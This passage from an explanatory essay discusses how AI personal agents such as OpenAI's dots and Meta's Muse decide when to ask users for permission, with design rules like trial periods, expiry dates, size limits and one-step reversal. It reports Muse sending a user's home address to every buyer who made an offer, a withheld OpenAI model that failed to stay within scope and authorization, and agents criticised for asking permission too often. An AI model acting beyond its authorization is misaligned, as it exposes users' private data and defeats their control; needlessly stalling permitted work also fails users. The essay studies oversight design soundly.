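Two organisers then used DoubleAgents for three real events, over 4 to 12 days each. They found it helpful but had to keep adjusting the rules, because real speakers behaved in ways that hadn't come up in the rehearsals. They also approved every action, so the deployments don't show what would have happened if the agent had sent emails without approval.

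Learning the Zoom policy saves the organiser from answering the same question twice, but the rule may be too broad. The organiser may have made an exception for a professor they were keen to get, and might have wanted a student from their own department to come in person.

### Permission already given

Companies have good reason to make agents ask fewer questions. Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* reports that users of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, complained that it kept asking them for help with tasks it should have managed alone. The article also points out that users can't start a task and walk away if the agent needs approval for every important step.

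OpenAI's dots had the same problem at first. Infobae reports that in October Alexander Embiricos, who leads the company's product team for businesses, acknowledged criticism of the conservative early settings, under which dots constantly asked for permission, and said the company would adjust them. In December, OpenAI announced that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, but would still check before important actions. Users must approve every purchase and, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, can write their own rules about which actions need approval.

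Asking too often can also make the questions useless, because someone who gets thirty requests a day may start to approve them without reading. The agent then acts whether or not the change is right, and the user still spends time on each question. With the values used earlier, asking would then be worth 15p − 11, which is always 1 point less than acting without asking.

A user may not realise how much an approval covers. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Meta's Muse to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a message template that included his home address for pickup. Robb expected it to check with him before sending the address to anyone, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Muse sent the message to everyone who made him an offer.

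Muse had acted within the permission that Robb gave it, and asking again would have been the kind of repeated question that users complain about. An agent can avoid both kinds of complaint if it can tell a repeated decision from a new one. Sending the address to a buyer whose offer Robb had accepted is a different decision from sending it to everyone who made an offer. Similarly, a user who approves ten extra minutes for Tuesday's pasta has probably approved the same for Wednesday's, but not for Sunday lunch with guests.

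OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how a dot decides whether an earlier permission covers a new case, or how often it gets this wrong. The company clearly considers the issue important. In September, it withheld a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which an OpenAI safety executive said "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Embiricos has also said that dots need much finer-grained controls. These could help people like Robb, but they would also give users more settings to misunderstand.

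### Trials, expiry dates, limits and reversal

Some simple rules can limit the damage when an agent misjudges its confidence or its permission.

| Rule | For the cooking slot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | The agent predicts what the user will want for several weeks before it changes anything | Covers only situations that come up during the trial |
| Expiry date | The buffer ends after three months unless the user renews it | Adds questions and can remove a buffer that the user still needs |
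| Limit on size | The agent may add up to 15 minutes to the user's own 30 | A small change can still do great harm |
| One-step reversal | One tap restores the 30-minute slot | Works only if the user notices in time |

A trial period lets the agent check its calibration before its mistakes matter, but it can take a long time. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 29 correct predictions in a row, so it takes about that many, or six weeks of weekday dinners, to give good evidence that an agent is above a 90% threshold for acting. If the user can easily undo changes and reliably notices them, the threshold is only 50%, and five correct predictions in a row are enough. A designer can therefore shorten the trial by making changes easier to undo.

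Rehearsals like those in DoubleAgents are faster still, because they compress weeks of work into minutes. But they test the agent against simulated people, who may be easier to predict than real ones.

An expiry date protects against preferences that change without the agent noticing. Letting the buffer expire also shows whether dinner still runs late without it, since the user may have been slowing down to fill the longer slot. If the user ignores the renewal question, the buffer should end, because silence is weak evidence that they want to keep it.

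A limit on the size of changes works best if the agent measures them from the slot the user chose. If it may add 5 minutes to whatever the slot was last week, it can stretch a 30-minute slot to an hour in six weeks without breaking the rule. With a limit of 15 minutes above the chosen slot, the cook who uses half of any extra time would end up with 45 minutes instead of 50. Someone who needs 20 more minutes would be five short, so the agent should ask when it reaches the limit instead of stopping silently.

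Like deletion, reversal has to cover the stored preference as well as the calendar entry. It should also cover anything else the agent changed because of the longer slot, such as the time of a call.

Some actions can't be undone. Muse couldn't take back Robb's address once it had sent the messages. An expiry date on the permission to share his address would have helped only if it had passed before the next offer arrived. A limit on who could receive the address, such as one agreed buyer per item, would have suited his case better.
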